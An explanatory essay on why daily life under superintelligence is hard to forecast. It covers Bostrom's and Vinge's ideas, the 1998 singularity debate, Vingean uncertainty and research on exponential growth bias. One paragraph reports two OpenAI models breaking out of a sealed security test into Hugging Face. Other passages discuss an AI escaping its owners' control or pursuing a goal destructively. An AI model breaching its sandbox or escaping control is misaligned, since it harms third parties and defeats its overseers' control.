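# What superintelligence would mean for everyday life: why it is hard to forecast and how the public can reason about it

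## What is superintelligence, and what would a forecast of daily life have to say?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intelligence far above that of the most capable humans. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Nobody has built one, but company heads and governments are planning for the possibility, and they disagree about how it would change everyday life. Some expect it to end disease and the need to earn a living. Others expect mass unemployment or human extinction, and some think the question can't be answered.

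### The definitions

The idea of superintelligence predates the word, and an early version appears in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, where the statistician Good (1966) imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. This "intelligence explosion" would leave human minds far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and used "singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes our old models of the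 future fail.

Bostrom's earliest definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), is more detailed than his famous one. It requires an intellect that far outdoes the ablest people in nearly every field, "including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills". A program that only plays chess does not qualify, however well it plays. Large companies and the scientific community do not qualify either. They can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and Bostrom noted that nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". He left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious.

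A superintelligence need not be all-powerful. *Superintelligent* (Yudkowsky, 2016) requires a machine to be either far better than every human in a given domain or as good as anyone could be. The second option covers games like noughts and crosses, where two careful players always draw, so even a superintelligence could only draw against a careful player.

### Faster minds and better minds

A mind can outdo ours by being quicker, or by having thoughts we would never reach however much time we had. Bostrom's simplest example of a quick mind is an emulation, a detailed computer copy of a human brain running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) includes a passage from his book in which an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed equal 40,000 hours of human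 thought, or about four and a half years without sleep.

To a mind that thinks far faster than ours, the outside world would seem almost still. A dropped teacup would seem to take hours to reach the carpet. But thinking faster doesn't speed up physical events, which limits how much speed alone could change daily life. If a drug trial has to follow patients for five years, a fast thinker would also have to wait five years, unless it had a better idea that made the trial unnecessary.

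Bostrom uses the term "quality superintelligence" for the ability to have better ideas. *Quality superintelligence*, a short wiki entry by Pablo and Leo, describes a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent. The usual comparison is with the gap between people and other animals. A dog with a thousand years to think would not arrive at algebra. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, uses the example of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

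Bostrom calls many lesser minds working together collective superintelligence, and people disagree about how much adding more minds would help. According to the notes, someone who thinks ten times faster finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. A commenter, PhilGoetz, estimated from his own unpublished count that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed the inability of science to absorb what scientists produce, while others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. Under either explanation, a million extra researchers in a data centre might bring much less than a million researchers' worth of progress.

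Forecasters can at least try to estimate the effects of greater speed by asking what today's best experts could do with centuries to work. Nobody has a comparable way to estimate the effects of higher-quality thinking. In his short essay *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) suggested that machines' qualitative advantages might matter more than their speed and memory, though the qualitative advantages are harder to predict.

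### Where AI stands in December 2026

The strongest models open to the public are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof has 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. OpenAI had already solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September, and it published 706 results at once in October, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Models also work as agents, carrying out long tasks with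 little or no supervision. In one Anthropic experiment, Fable 5.2 ran more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced an operating system that boots on a laptop, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The models are weaker at open-ended work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what its user wanted. Its consistency is also limited. On a test of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, it got 62.5% of them right on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

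In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, on One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies AI at work, considers a lower bar than superintelligence. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and he judges Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there, with gaps in the middle of many tasks. His definition leaves out the physical world and dealings with other people, and so leaves out most actual jobs. Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence includes social skills and general wisdom, so mathematical ability alone, even at this level, does not meet it.

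The US government now uses "super intelligence" as a name for all AI. In the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, President Donald Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". A week earlier he had told the United Nations that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Section 3 of the order, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new name the same legal meaning as the old one. That meaning covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, so it includes email spam filters. In the order, Trump also asked his science adviser to propose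 a new statutory definition within 60 days.

So the word has two meanings, and both are in use. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found a State Department page that describes a programme as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times further down. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Spelling is the easiest way for a reader to tell which meaning is intended. The industry usually writes one word and means an intellect beyond ours, while the administration writes two capitalised words and means all AI. A headline about Super Intelligence in a government office may therefore just be about a chatbot.

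### The parts of an ordinary life

"Everyday life" is too large a thing to forecast in one piece. It comes apart into questions that somebody could later check.

| Part of life | What a forecast would have to say |
|---|---|
| Work and income | How many hours a typical adult works for pay, and how much of a household's income comes from wages |
| Prices | What rent, food, power and care cost relative to that income |
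| Health and lifespan | At what age people die, and how many of their years they spend in good health |
| Time use | How an ordinary weekday divides between work, chores, care, sleep and leisure |
| Relationships | How many close ties people have with one another, and how much of their company is a machine |
| Safety | The yearly chance of death by accident, crime, war or a catastrophe that spares almost nobody |
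| A say in decisions | Whether voters, employees and patients can still change a decision that they dislike |

A forecast may expect some parts of daily life to improve and others to get worse. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an early attempt at this kind of forecast, Good (1962) expected intelligent machines to eliminate disease and, as a result, cause overpopulation. Efficient robots would put people out of work. The machines would then have to offer useful political and economic suggestions "to compensate for the problems created by their own existence". Good's forecast covers health, work and, in a way, who makes decisions, but not how unemployed people would spend their days or with whom.

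A prediction that life will be "better" averages over all these rows and over different people. Cheap machine labour, for example, could help someone who lives on investments and hurt someone who lives on wages. The safety row differs from the others because the catastrophe it covers would leave no daily life for them to describe.

### Arrival, ability and use

Every row depends on three separate unknowns: arrival (whether and when superintelligence comes), ability (what it could do), and use (what its makers, its owners and governments would do with it). Bostrom's 2009 essay treated them separately. He thought human-level AI might be a couple of decades away, or many decades, or centuries, and that nobody was in a position to know which (expert dates have moved a good deal since). He was confident about ability, and listed medical nanotechnology, new weapons, lifelike virtual worlds and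 a great talent for persuasion. He called it an open question whether all this would turn out well, and said the answer might depend on the conditions people create at the start.

Public argument tends to run the three together. Take the claim that superintelligence will have freed ordinary families from cancer by 2045. For this to come true, superintelligence has to arrive in time, it has to be able to cure cancer, and families have to get the cure. The probability of the whole is the product of the parts, each taken on the assumption that the ones before it have come true:

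P(claim) = P(arrival) × P(ability, given arrival) × P(use, given both)

Suppose Ann gives these steps probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and Ben gives them 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. Both get an overall probability of about 16%. But Ann thinks the cure is coming and that most people will not get it, while Ben doubts that the machine will exist. They would want different things from a government, so a single number for "will AI cure cancer?" gives a citizen little information.

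Asking how a superintelligence would be used also assumes that somebody controls it. Good warned about this when he made docility a condition, and people in the industry worry about it now. Giella quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as writing recently that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people in every field. If Wang is right about such a machine, its owners' plans would determine very little of what it does.

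### Forecast, scenario, analogy

People make three kinds of statement about life under superintelligence, and each is judged by a different test. The Riemann hypothesis provides examples of all three.

A forecast is a statement about what will happen, with a probability and a date, that can be scored afterwards. Before Alpöge's proof, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with a strong record at prediction, whether another of the Millennium problems would be solved by the end of 2026. These are seven famous mathematical problems, including Riemann, that each carry a million-dollar prize. The superforecasters gave it a 10% chance, according to Understanding AI. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared distance between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The event happened, so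 their score is (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81, while an answer of 50% would have scored 0.25. Judging a forecaster takes many such questions, because things with a 10% chance do happen one time in ten. The mathematician Terence Tao's speculation that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050 is harder to score because it had a date but no probability.

A scenario is a consistent story about one way things could go, not a prediction that they will go that way. In Bostrom's 2014 book, an AI given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware to finish the job. Claude's part in the real proof involved nothing like this, but that does not refute the story, because Bostrom never gave it a probability or a date. He used it to show how a harmless-sounding goal could lead to disaster. The fair test of a scenario is whether each step could follow from the one before.

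After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for many years, compared it to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Uranium at that level is not yet bomb material, but most of the work of getting there is done. The comparison holds only if the skill that produced the proof is likewise most of the way to skill at everything else. It may not be. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

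## Can people predict what a smarter mind will do?

The best-known argument that nobody can forecast life under superintelligence began as a problem in writing fiction. In 1966 Vinge published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about amplifying a mind by wiring it to computerised data. He never wrote the sequel he thought important, about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied with a letter that began "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author has to decide what a character does next, and Vinge could not work out what somebody far cleverer than himself would decide. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many pages on AI safety, opens with Vinge's account of the letter.

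### Vinge's wall

In 1983 Vinge wrote in the magazine *Omni* that a "stone wall" blocks any clear view of the future (quoted in the online magazine Mindplex). Ten years later, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) gave the full argument. Vinge thought superhuman intelligence might arise in computers, in large networks, in people closely linked to computers, or in people whose brains biologists had improved. Judging by the steady improvement of hardware, he expected one of these routes to succeed within thirty years. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

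Vinge also argued from speed. Animals often adapt to a new problem no faster than natural selection works. People can try out possibilities in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines would run such trials faster still and could use them to design better machines. Vinge concluded that the change would be as large as the one from animals to humans, and that "our old models must be discarded". He thought writers of technically careful science fiction had felt this first, because their job was to work out where technology would lead, and they now met "an opaque wall across the future". For the months after this change, he had "only analogies to point to".

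Vinge also distinguished weak from strong superhumanity, which roughly matches Bostrom's later distinction between speed and quality. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-like mind running fast, and even that worried him. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. A prisoner could spend a year planning an escape while about half a minute passed for the captors. Vinge thought strong superhumanity, which would go beyond speed, was the better guide to the world after the singularity, and he complained that most speculation considered only the weak kind. He could describe the strong kind only in outline, as minds that copy and merge parts of themselves, so that the idea of a separate person no longer fits.

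In a 1997 interview, reprinted in part in More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge compared Mark Twain with a goldfish. If a time machine brought Twain to 1997, you could explain to him in a day or two how the world works, but a goldfish given the same lessons would remain "permanently clueless". Vinge expected the singularity to put people in the goldfish's position, whereas earlier technological change had put them in Twain's.

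Vinge kept to his dates, though he called the singularity only one of the more plausible scenarios. In *The Technological Singularity*, a set of notes for a talk, Vinge (2010) asked whether people had learned any more about the world after it and answered "no". He died in March 2024, and the period he predicted ends in four years. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that we are already "in the singularity". Riemer and Peter (2026), two academics in Sydney, disagreed in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. They pointed out that a model's internal settings stay fixed while people use it, and that making a smarter one takes another training run, which people start.

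A system can be unpredictable without improving itself. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not rewrite its program during a game, yet its programmers could not tell which move it would play next.

### Vinge's principle

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in a domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. Suppose Ann, a club chess player, could always predict Deep Blue's next move. She could then play that move herself against any opponent, and would play as well as Deep Blue. Since she is a weaker player, she cannot always predict its moves.

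People often take this to prove more than it does. Ann cannot predict every move, but she may predict many. For example, even a beginner can name the next move if only one legal move gets the king out of check. Ann also fails only if she has to work without help and in a reasonable time. A commenter on the Arbital page asked whether someone could find Deep Blue's move by working through its program on paper. In principle someone could, but Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second, so a person checking one a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its calculation.

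The principle also doesn't apply to domains so simple and closed that people already know the best move, such as noughts and crosses. Some everyday tasks are like this. If a superintelligence and a person both add up a restaurant bill correctly, they will get the same total.

### Surer of the result than of the moves

People can be unsure what a smarter agent will do but fairly sure what its actions will achieve, which is called Vingean uncertainty. Yudkowsky gives an everyday example in *Belief in Intelligence*. A friend drives him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict which way the car will go at each junction, but he is confident that it will reach the airport because he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the roads.

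A thought experiment on Arbital adds a second chess machine, RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. If there are 20 and you have no idea, you give each of them 5%. RandomBlue picks its moves at random using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both machines, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

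Suppose five of the 20 moves on each turn avoid a serious mistake. RandomBlue is equally likely to play any of the 20, so its chance of getting through ten turns without a serious mistake is (1/4)¹⁰, about one in a million. Deep Blue may get through all ten because it compares the moves before choosing. If Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, you have reason to fear that it has seen something you missed, whereas if RandomBlue plays the same move, you can expect to win sooner.

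So a list of probabilities for the next move, however honest, leaves out something you know about the player. Chess has a measure for the missing part. Elo ratings are numbers that rise when a player wins and fall when the player loses. If one player's rating is higher by d points, that player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

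In chess, the Elo formula gives a player's expected score per game from the difference between the two players' ratings. Equal players each have an expected score of 0.5. With a lead of 400 points, the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. With a lead of 800, it is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. The formula doesn't include the position on the board or the next move. Somebody who knows only that one player leads by 800 points can expect that player to score about 99 points in 100 games, but can't say how any one game will open. As the lead grows, the result becomes easier to predict, while the moves become, if anything, harder to predict.

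### From the chessboard to the household

Vinge's wall assumes that if we cannot predict a smarter mind's moves, we cannot predict the world it makes. Chess shows that this does not follow automatically. Observers who know what a strong agent wants can forecast the result almost as well without knowing its moves. The result is hidden too only if they lack something else, and in daily life they lack several things.

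Predicting what a smarter mind will do depends most on knowing its goal. The rules of chess define winning, and both players accept them. No rule defines winning for a town, where a tenant wants lower rent and the landlord wants higher rent. If only one of them has a superintelligence working for them, that person will probably get the rent they want. If both have equally strong ones, the Elo formula gives each side an expected score of 0.5, which doesn't help an onlooker predict the rent.

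Superintelligence also has no track record. An 800-point gap in Elo ratings helps predict who will win a chess game because both players earned their ratings over many past games of chess. Nobody has watched a superintelligence run a health service or a pension system, so confidence that it would succeed there rests on an argument from its general ability.

Knowing a superintelligence's goal still leaves much about the outcome unknown. Yudkowsky notes that "Kasparov wins" covers a vast number of final board positions. The players care only about the win, but an ordinary household in a world rearranged by a superintelligence may be more like a pawn than a player. Knowing that the superintelligence will achieve its goal may therefore not tell the household what will happen to it.

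In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a small example of this problem. Two of its models had broken out of a sealed security test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Riemer and Peter say the models were simply optimising to solve the test. If so, anyone could have predicted their aim, but the harm came from how they pursued it, and Hugging Face was not even part of the test. Much of what people would want to know about daily life under superintelligence concerns such side effects.

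People can predict some of what a smarter mind will do without knowing its goal. A thought experiment on Arbital describes people who find a giant alien machine with metal pipes, which keep their shape, and superconducting cables, which carry power with little waste. They can tell that a capable designer built it and that it moves energy around, even though they don't know what the energy is for. Similarly, a forecaster who has no idea what a superintelligence is trying to do could still guess that it would need electricity and materials, because almost any large project does. That guess is relevant to the price of power, but it doesn't help predict how a family would spend its Sunday.

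### Limits that bind any mind

Some forecasts hold however clever the machine is, because they rest on physical limits. Heating a litre of water from 20°C to boiling takes about 0.09 kilowatt-hours of heat, whatever the kettle's design. Michael Nielsen, a quantum theorist who commented on Vinge's essay in 1998, collected less familiar examples. One is that, under accepted physics, no signal can travel faster than light. Another is that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, which physicists proved in 1982 using only facts available since the 1920s. So people can discover new limits on future technology before they invent it.

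Growth has a similar limit. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) notes that the volume of space anyone can reach grows at most with the cube of the time available, so doubling the time gives at most eight times the volume. An economy that needs physical resources therefore cannot keep doubling at a steady rate forever, even if it expands into space.

Chaos limits foresight itself. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote of "singular points", such as a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside, where a deviation too small to notice decides which valley it falls into. There, in words that Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes, "prediction… becomes impossible". In a chaotic system small errors grow at a roughly steady rate, so better measurement gains surprisingly little time. Suppose the errors in a weather model double every two days:

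extra days of useful forecast = 2 × log₂(improvement in accuracy)

If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by about 20 days, and measurements a million times more accurate by about 40. The real gain is smaller because errors at small scales grow faster. A superintelligence would face the same limit, so it could not predict in January whether it will rain on a particular day in August unless it controlled the weather.

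That exception matters because steering a system can be easier than predicting it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that a thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without forecasting the weather. Chaos therefore puts a firm limit on what a smarter mind could foresee and a looser one on what it could bring about. It also makes some details of future lives impossible for anyone to predict, with or without superintelligence.

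Nielsen admitted that physical limits are "arguably not so interesting" and that he was unsure how much anyone could say about future institutions. Physical limits rule out some futures but leave a very large number possible.

### The 1998 debate

*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* carefully examined Vinge's claim in public in September 1998. The economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Vinge then replied, and two weeks of open argument followed on an email list.

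Bostrom objected that "the singularity" bundled together claims that could come apart. He called them Verticality, meaning a very steep rise in the speed of progress, Superintelligence, and Unpredictability. The first two could be true and the third false. He also thought Unpredictability far stronger than it sounds. It says that people know little about the world afterwards, and also that they cannot know anything about it. A person who believed that would have no reason to steer. To prefer policy A to policy B, you need some ground for thinking that a good outcome is likelier under A, even if the difference is only 51% against 50%, and that small difference is already knowledge about the world beyond the wall. (Philosophers discuss the general predicament under the name of cluelessness.)

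Vinge's own essay is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that people cannot predict what a smarter mind will do. He writes that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions" and can make things happen in less harmful ways, although he doubts that they will know which intervention is right.

Bostrom also made some predictions. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and several competing ones to follow economic logic in some respects. He thought a superintelligence would get its values from its makers unless they made a serious mistake, so people could narrow down the future by asking what those makers were likely to want. His later example of an AI that wrecks the solar system to prove a theorem shows how much this method depends on the makers avoiding such a mistake. Even if people knew those values, he said,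 it might be hard to calculate what world would best satisfy them, or to grasp what living in it would feel like.

Anders Sandberg, a researcher on future technology, separated three meanings of "singularity". In the first, people turn into something unknowable, or something unknowable succeeds them. In the second, the singularity is the inflexion point where progress begins to slow. In the third, it is a "wall" or "prediction horizon", the date after which people cannot foresee or understand much. If progress slows after an inflexion point, the decades that follow might be easier to forecast than the ones before. Sandberg thought the first meaning was the most dangerous, because discussions that adopt it tend to stop at "we cannot predict anything".

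By 2009 Sandberg had counted nine meanings of "singularity", in three main groups: accelerating change, the intelligence explosion and the prediction horizon. Yudkowsky (2007) argued that these three schools support one another in their mild forms but contradict one another in their strong forms. For instance, anyone who extends today's computing trends past superintelligence to describe the year 2099 contradicts the prediction-horizon claim that people cannot foresee what happens after superintelligence arrives.

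Hanson rejected the comparison between people and goldfish. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas people have general language and theories of what minds are. He thought our view of the future fades into "a fog of possibilities," as it always has, rather than ending at a wall. He later wrote a book, *The Age of Em*, describing a society of emulated minds. Another commentator, Damien Sullivan, suspected that a patient person could follow any thought a superior mind might have, given enough time and data.

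In November 2026, Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that runs to 17 million lines. Reading it at a line a second for eight hours a day would take nearly 600 days, without pausing to understand any of it. Mathematicians still know that the theorem is true, because a computer checked the steps. People can sometimes be sure of a result even when they can't, in practice, follow how it was reached.

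In an open discussion partly preserved in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hal Finney used the animal comparison to argue that some prediction might be possible. Insects do not understand people, but a butterfly's instinct to avoid large animals works well enough as a prediction of human behaviour to keep some butterflies out of nets, and cockroaches do very well in our kitchens. By analogy, people might predict superintelligences in the few respects that human ideas can capture. The comparison is less comforting than Finney made it sound. Cockroaches cannot anticipate pest control, even though evolution fitted insects to live alongside large animals over a very long time, and nothing has prepared people in that way for superintelligence.

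In his replies to the commentators, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a human-level mind could understand higher ones in a general way. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he increasingly found a more level-headed view plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person, with extraordinarily good intuition underneath. He was willing to defend the claim that progress after superintelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than progress before it. He added that if the change came slowly, speculating about superhumans would be a matter of life and death.

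Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, accepted the weaker wording but disputed the timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants might be hard to imagine after a billion years, whereas Vinge expected a comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman machine. Vinge reasoned that faster processors bring faster progress. Hanson replied that progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the twentieth century with little change in economic growth. Finney answered that computers might not yet have supplied enough thinking to matter.

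Nobody settled the point. Vinge ranked the possibilities in his reply on the list, *Singularity* (1998). He thought a very fast takeoff through many small connected devices was most likely, followed by no singularity at all, because programmers would fail to manage complexity. Hanson gave up, complaining that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come with superhumans. Vinge's ranking is still more useful to the public than his image of a wall that blocks prediction, because it shows what he expected and which outcomes would count against him.

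### How much of the difficulty this accounts for

Vinge's principle doesn't affect predictions of when superintelligence will arrive. His dates were uncertain because of ordinary scientific ignorance about brains. At a 1992 workshop, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of a human brain's power, while others thought they might be short by a factor of ten billion.

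Readers have good reason to distrust anyone who describes in detail the medicines or machines that a superintelligence would invent, since a person who could design them would not need the superintelligence to invent them. They have much less reason to distrust a conditional forecast such as "if it is set to cure this disease, and a cure is physically possible, it will probably find one", because the forecaster needs to know only the aim and the limits, not the method.

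How people would use a superintelligence depends mostly on owners, voters and governments. They are hard to predict, but they are not smarter than the forecaster, so Vinge's argument about predicting smarter minds does not apply to them. It would apply if the machine escaped their control and pursued its own goals. Forecasters could then expect it to achieve those goals without knowing what they were, and every part of daily life, including safety, would depend on them.

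## Why is such a life hard to picture, even where it can be reasoned about?

Somebody can accept a forecast about superintelligence and still be unable to picture the life it describes. Psychologists have found several habits of mind that distort how people imagine such a life. Some lead people to expect too little change, because they underestimate compounding growth and assume that their own tastes and values will stay as they are. Others lead people to expect too much. People exaggerate the importance of whichever difference they are thinking about, and they tend to rank intelligence on a single scale, so a machine that beats them at one thing seems superior at everything. Nearly all the experiments concerned pollution, epidemics, personality or the weather rather than AI, so applying their findings to superintelligence is an inference.

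### Growth that compounds

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed students at Penn State an invented pollution index that rose from 3 in 1970 to 7, 20, 55 and then 148 in 1974, and asked them for an intuitive prediction for 1979. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the same growth would take the index to roughly 22,000 by 1979. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that about 90% of the participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

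The answers fitted a simple model. People seemed to notice that the growth compounded, but they used too small an exponent, typically less than a fifth of the true one, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978). If the true exponent is b per year, then over n years:

true growth = e^(bn)

intuitive growth ≈ e^(0.2bn), or less

Someone who uses a fifth of the true exponent expects five years to bring as much growth as one year actually does. If the pollution index starts at 148, they would predict about 400 after five years.

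Later experiments found the same error in other settings. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) had 521 people extend trends on scatterplots. They extended straight lines accurately but underestimated noisy exponential growth. In March 2020, while coronavirus cases were multiplying in the United States, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to guess the national total for each of the past five days. The guesses were too high for the early days and too low for the last ones, and on average people underestimated the growth by 45.7% (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020).

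How growth is described affects how well people estimate it. Lammers's team told another group the current number of cases, said it was doubling every three days, and asked for the total 15 days later. Participants who worked it out in three-day steps gave final figures 173% higher than those who went straight to the total, and they were more willing to support social distancing. In *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), people were told that infections were either growing by 26% a day or doubling every three days, which is the same rate. The median answers were 15,000 and 256,000 respectively, while the correct answer was almost a million. People who underestimate fast growth also underestimate what slowing it would achieve. When asked how many infections would be prevented by slowing the growth from 26% to 9% a day, the 26% group gave a median answer of 8,600, while the correct answer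 was about 986,000.

Some measures of AI grow in this way. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites a trend in which capabilities double every seven months, or more than triple each year. Over five years, they would multiply by about 380. A person who made the Penn State students' mistake would expect them to multiply by about 3.3.

Neither number measures how much an ordinary day would change, and it is unclear whether the trend holds for real-world tasks. Exponential growth also ends, as when an epidemic slows because it runs short of people to infect. People who have learned to distrust their intuition about such growth can overcorrect by assuming it will continue forever.

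In two experiments with several hundred Americans, Nathan Meikle and Bryan Bonner found that participants tended to underestimate AI's capabilities because of exponential growth bias, according to the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds* (2024). Participants also rejected the unwelcome consequences of rapid progress even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves. Meikle attributed this to wishful thinking, saying that most people do not want machines to be smarter than humans, so they conclude that it won't happen.

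Expertise does not reliably solve this problem. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI's scores on two difficult tests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they predicted too little progress, and did so again in a later contest for 2023, while AI experts' predictions were lower still. The contests don't show why the predictions were too low, though ordinary caution may be the reason.

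### The person who will be living there

When people picture life in twenty years, they usually imagine themselves in it as they are now. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, tested how well people foresee changes in themselves. They recruited 7,519 adults aged 18 to 68 through the website of a French television show about happiness and had them fill in a short personality questionnaire. Participants were then randomly assigned to answer it again either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to in ten years.

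The researchers compared, for example, the change that 30-year-olds predicted for the next decade with the change that 40-year-olds remembered from the past decade. Throughout adult life, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. Other groups showed the same pattern in their values and preferences, including their favourite music and best friend.

To check whether the older people had exaggerated how much they had changed, the team used an American survey that had measured the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. The agreement score between the two measurements was 0.52, where a higher score means less change. In the French sample, the score was almost the same for present and remembered personality, at 0.51, but higher for present and predicted personality, at 0.65. So people seemed to remember about the right amount of change but predict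 too little.

Quoidbach and colleagues also asked 170 people about concert tickets. One group was willing to pay an average of $129 now to see their current favourite band in ten years. The other was willing to pay an average of $80 to see a concert this week by the band that was their favourite ten years ago.

One explanation the researchers offered is that people find it hard to imagine how they will change, and may take that difficulty as a sign that change is unlikely. If they do the same with whole societies, many will dismiss life under superintelligence as improbable because they can't picture it. Tim Urban describes something similar on his blog Wait But Why. People who heard in 1988 how important the internet would be could judge the claim only by the computers they knew, which made it hard to believe.

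Critics have found weaknesses in the concert study and the personality studies. In his 2013 article *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, the psychology writer Christian Jarrett pointed out that nobody had recorded people's predictions and then checked how the same people actually changed. Someone who expects to become either shyer or more outgoing, but cannot tell which, might also sensibly predict no change in extraversion. The researchers had partly met this objection by asking 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person", and they found the same gap. Jarrett also thought the concert comparison was unfair, because people looking back at an old favourite band know whether its later albums were any good.

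Culture seems to matter too. Guo and Spina (2019), in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, repeated the personality study with 76 British students and 99 Chinese students in Macau. The British students remembered more change in the past than they expected in the future (1.75 points against 1.05). The Chinese students remembered and expected about the same amount (1.20 and 1.17).

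Jarrett also asked whether the illusion extends to predictions about other people. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) partly answers this. The study asked 887 Americans how much various things change, on average, between ages 15 and 90. The participants rated personality traits as changing less than nearly everything else on the list. In records of 166,971 people in four countries, personality changed about as much as income, health or life satisfaction, and often more.

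This affects what people say about a future with superintelligence. A teacher who says that she would be lost without her job, or would never want a machine for a friend, is reporting how she feels today. She may be right about how she will feel in 2046, but if the studies are a guide, she is probably too sure, and the tastes of a generation that has grown up with such machines are even harder for her to predict.

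### One difference at a time

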